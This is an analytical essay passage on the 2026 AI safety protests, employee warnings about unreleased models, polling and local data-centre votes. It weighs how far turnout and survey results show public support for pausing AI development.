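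On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. An employee who tells a reporter about unreleased models may be risking a job, so doing this shows more commitment than a signature. Employees are also better informed, since outsiders can't test those models. But "many" could mean 30 people or 3,000, and an official can't judge what each of them had seen.

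Staff fears are evidence about how dangerous the models are, but almost no evidence about public opinion. Evidence of danger may be enough for some officials. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026), published the day before the Axios report, quotes a congresswoman who asked "How many more of the engineers and scientists" at leading AI companies would have to give warnings before Congress regulated the industry. She was arguing from what insiders knew, so the size of a protest outside OpenAI would have been irrelevant to her argument.

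### Are the protests growing?

Turnout at AI protests varied widely in 2026:

| Date | Place | Organisers | Main demand | Reported turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Company heads commit to a pause | Nearly 200 |
| 17 September | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | An end to the AI race | About two dozen |
| 20 October | San Francisco | Irreplaceable and partners | A freeze while the public and Congress set limits | About two dozen |
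| 21 November | City not reported | PauseAI | A moratorium on advanced AI | Around 1,000 |
| 5 December | London | Pull The Plug and Extinction Rebellion | Regulation and democratic oversight | Hundreds |

The March figure comes from Futurism, which describes a march from Anthropic's headquarters to OpenAI and xAI. Michaël Trazzi, one of the organisers, called it the largest AI safety protest in American history at the time. The September and October counts come from Torrez and KQED.

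The last two figures are less certain. Both come from a short article on an AI news site, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Jordan Mills, 2026), which also reports that PauseAI described the November rally as its largest. *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం* (Kumar, 2026), a Telugu-language report, confirms that the London march took place, with the same organisers and route from the BBC to Downing Street. Kumar calls it a huge protest but gives no number. The figure of 1,000 is best treated as provisional until a police count or a second reporter's estimate appears.

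The three larger protests took place at weekends and the two smallest on weekdays, when most people are at work or in class. So the drop in turnout by the autumn and the fortyfold rise a month later, shown in the last column, don't necessarily mean that the movement itself shrank and grew that much. The day isn't the whole explanation, since the protest of more than 100 people at Anthropic's stock market debut was on a Thursday.

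The protesters also wanted different things. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* objects to misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage, and asks for regulation. Some of the London marchers would probably not have joined a rally against human extinction, and vice versa. An official can conclude that the protesters all had a grievance about AI, but not that they all supported a pause.

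Comparisons between similar events are less dramatic and don't clearly show growth or decline. About 500 people joined the British march of February 2026, and hundreds joined the one in London in December. PauseAI's own record is more encouraging for the protesters. Foot reports that its first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, was Miller and one other person. If the November count is right, the wider organisation went from two people to about 1,000 in three years.

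The London march also shows how advertising affects how people judge a crowd. Pull The Plug's *Let People Control AI* advertised a "major national demonstration" and invited supporters to book buses to it. Hundreds of people would be an excellent turnout for a local AI group, but an official who had read that description might have expected thousands.

### Fifty small crowds

For the October walkout, Irreplaceable spread its supporters across 50 cities and campuses instead of bringing them to one place. If every site had drawn two dozen people, as San Francisco did, about 1,200 would have taken part. A single march of that size in Washington would have made a better photograph and might have received more national coverage.

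Fifty small crowds in different places are better evidence that concern is widespread than a single crowd is. One march can draw committed activists from across the country, but nobody can attend simultaneous rallies in Los Angeles and New York. Each rally also needs at least one local person willing to organise it. An official who suspected that only Bay Area technologists worried about AI should therefore have learned more from the list of places than from the headcount in Bayview.

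The list of partners makes the low turnout in San Francisco harder to excuse. Irreplaceable's page advertising the walkout names 18 partner organisations, including Women's March, the Sunrise Movement and National Nurses United. Groups like these can reach many more people than a new AI safety group. If they all promoted the event and two dozen people came, an official could reasonably infer that AI was a low priority for their members. If most of them only lent their names, the turnout is much weaker evidence of that. Expectations were also high outside the coalition. Ten days before the walkout, Bright (2026) predicted in *The anti-AI uprising is here* a backlash against AI that would make the riots then taking place in French schools look mild.

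Local and national officials would have judged the turnout differently. A small-town mayor might be as willing to listen to two dozen residents as the Flemish councillors in Leuschner's experiment were to ten. But the mayor can't freeze AI development, and may see the walkout as a matter for Congress.

A member of the House of Representatives answers to one district. If each of the walkout's 50 sites was in a different district, 50 members each had a small protest at home and the other 385 had none, so the walkout could look weak to nearly all of them. A party leader or a president, who needs support across the country, would have more reason to notice how widely the sites were spread and could see the walkout as broad.

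Local news may reach people who never saw the crowd. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) appeared two days before the event and described a "mass walkout". A protest spread across many places gives dozens of local newsrooms a story about their own area, but announcing a mass walkout also leads viewers to expect a larger crowd.

### Are polls just cheap talk?

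A sceptical politician could accept every poll in this section and still ignore the protesters. Answering a pollster is what economists call cheap talk, because respondents give up nothing by answering and commit themselves to nothing. Millions of people say they want AI slowed down, but a politician who does nothing about it will lose votes only if some of them act on that view.

The number of people who would switch candidates because of AI may be small. If AI is the main influence on 1 per cent of voters in a congressional district where 250,000 people vote, that is 2,500 people. Many would have chosen the same candidate anyway, so perhaps a fifth would switch. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so 500 switches change the margin by 1,000 votes, or 0.4 percentage points. That would change the result only in an extremely close race.

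Officials' advisers seem to have reasoned this way. When Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff in April which three issues would matter most to voters in November, 93 per cent included inflation and the cost of living, and only 6 per cent included AI or data centres. Staff with such low expectations would learn nothing new from a protest of two dozen people, but a crowd of several thousand would surprise them.

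The rallies after Coxon's resignation also support the sceptic. His warning had reached an enormous audience by mid-September, yet only about two dozen people attended the Dreamforce rally on the 17th. The organisers may have had little time to use the publicity, and the rally was on a Thursday morning. But two dozen people also came on 20 October, more than a month later, when 18 partner organisations backed the event. Wider attention to AI risk did not quickly lead to bigger weekday crowds in San Francisco.

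The argument is weaker as a reason to distrust what people tell pollsters. Someone answering an anonymous poll gains nothing by pretending to fear AI. But people may answer without much thought, and might change their answers if they heard the downsides of a pause. The similar results from Quinnipiac, AP-NORC and Ipsos make it unlikely that one badly worded question created the majority for slower development, but they can't show how firmly people hold that view.

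People can vote against data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, even when AI is a low priority for them. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports a May 2026 Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, 48 per cent of them strongly. Adam Mills reports that opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests in November, although the same electorate had put AI last among the things that drove their votes. People already voting needed to make only one more mark on the paper to oppose a data centre, so even those who cared mildly could do it.

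Data centres also featured in Ohio's Senate campaign, where CBS News (2026) found that people who opposed building them in their community voted for the winner, Sherrod Brown. This doesn't show that Brown won because of opposition to data centres, since those voters may have preferred a Democrat for other reasons.

Opposing a data centre is also different from fearing extinction. People may object to its noise, water use or effect on electricity bills, and a local vote can stop a building but not an AI model. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told Newsweek's post-election panel that voters felt the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, rather than being angry about any specific thing AI was doing. A politician can't easily satisfy such a general complaint, and protesters who want a pause can't assume that everyone who makes it supports one.

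Still, a politician who relies on voters' present priorities is assuming they won't change. If AI became the main influence on 10 per cent of voters instead of 1 per cent, the shift in the example above would grow from 0.4 to 4 percentage points, enough to decide many competitive races. The polls suggest which side most of those voters would start on, but neither the polls nor the size of a rally can show whether AI will become that important to them.
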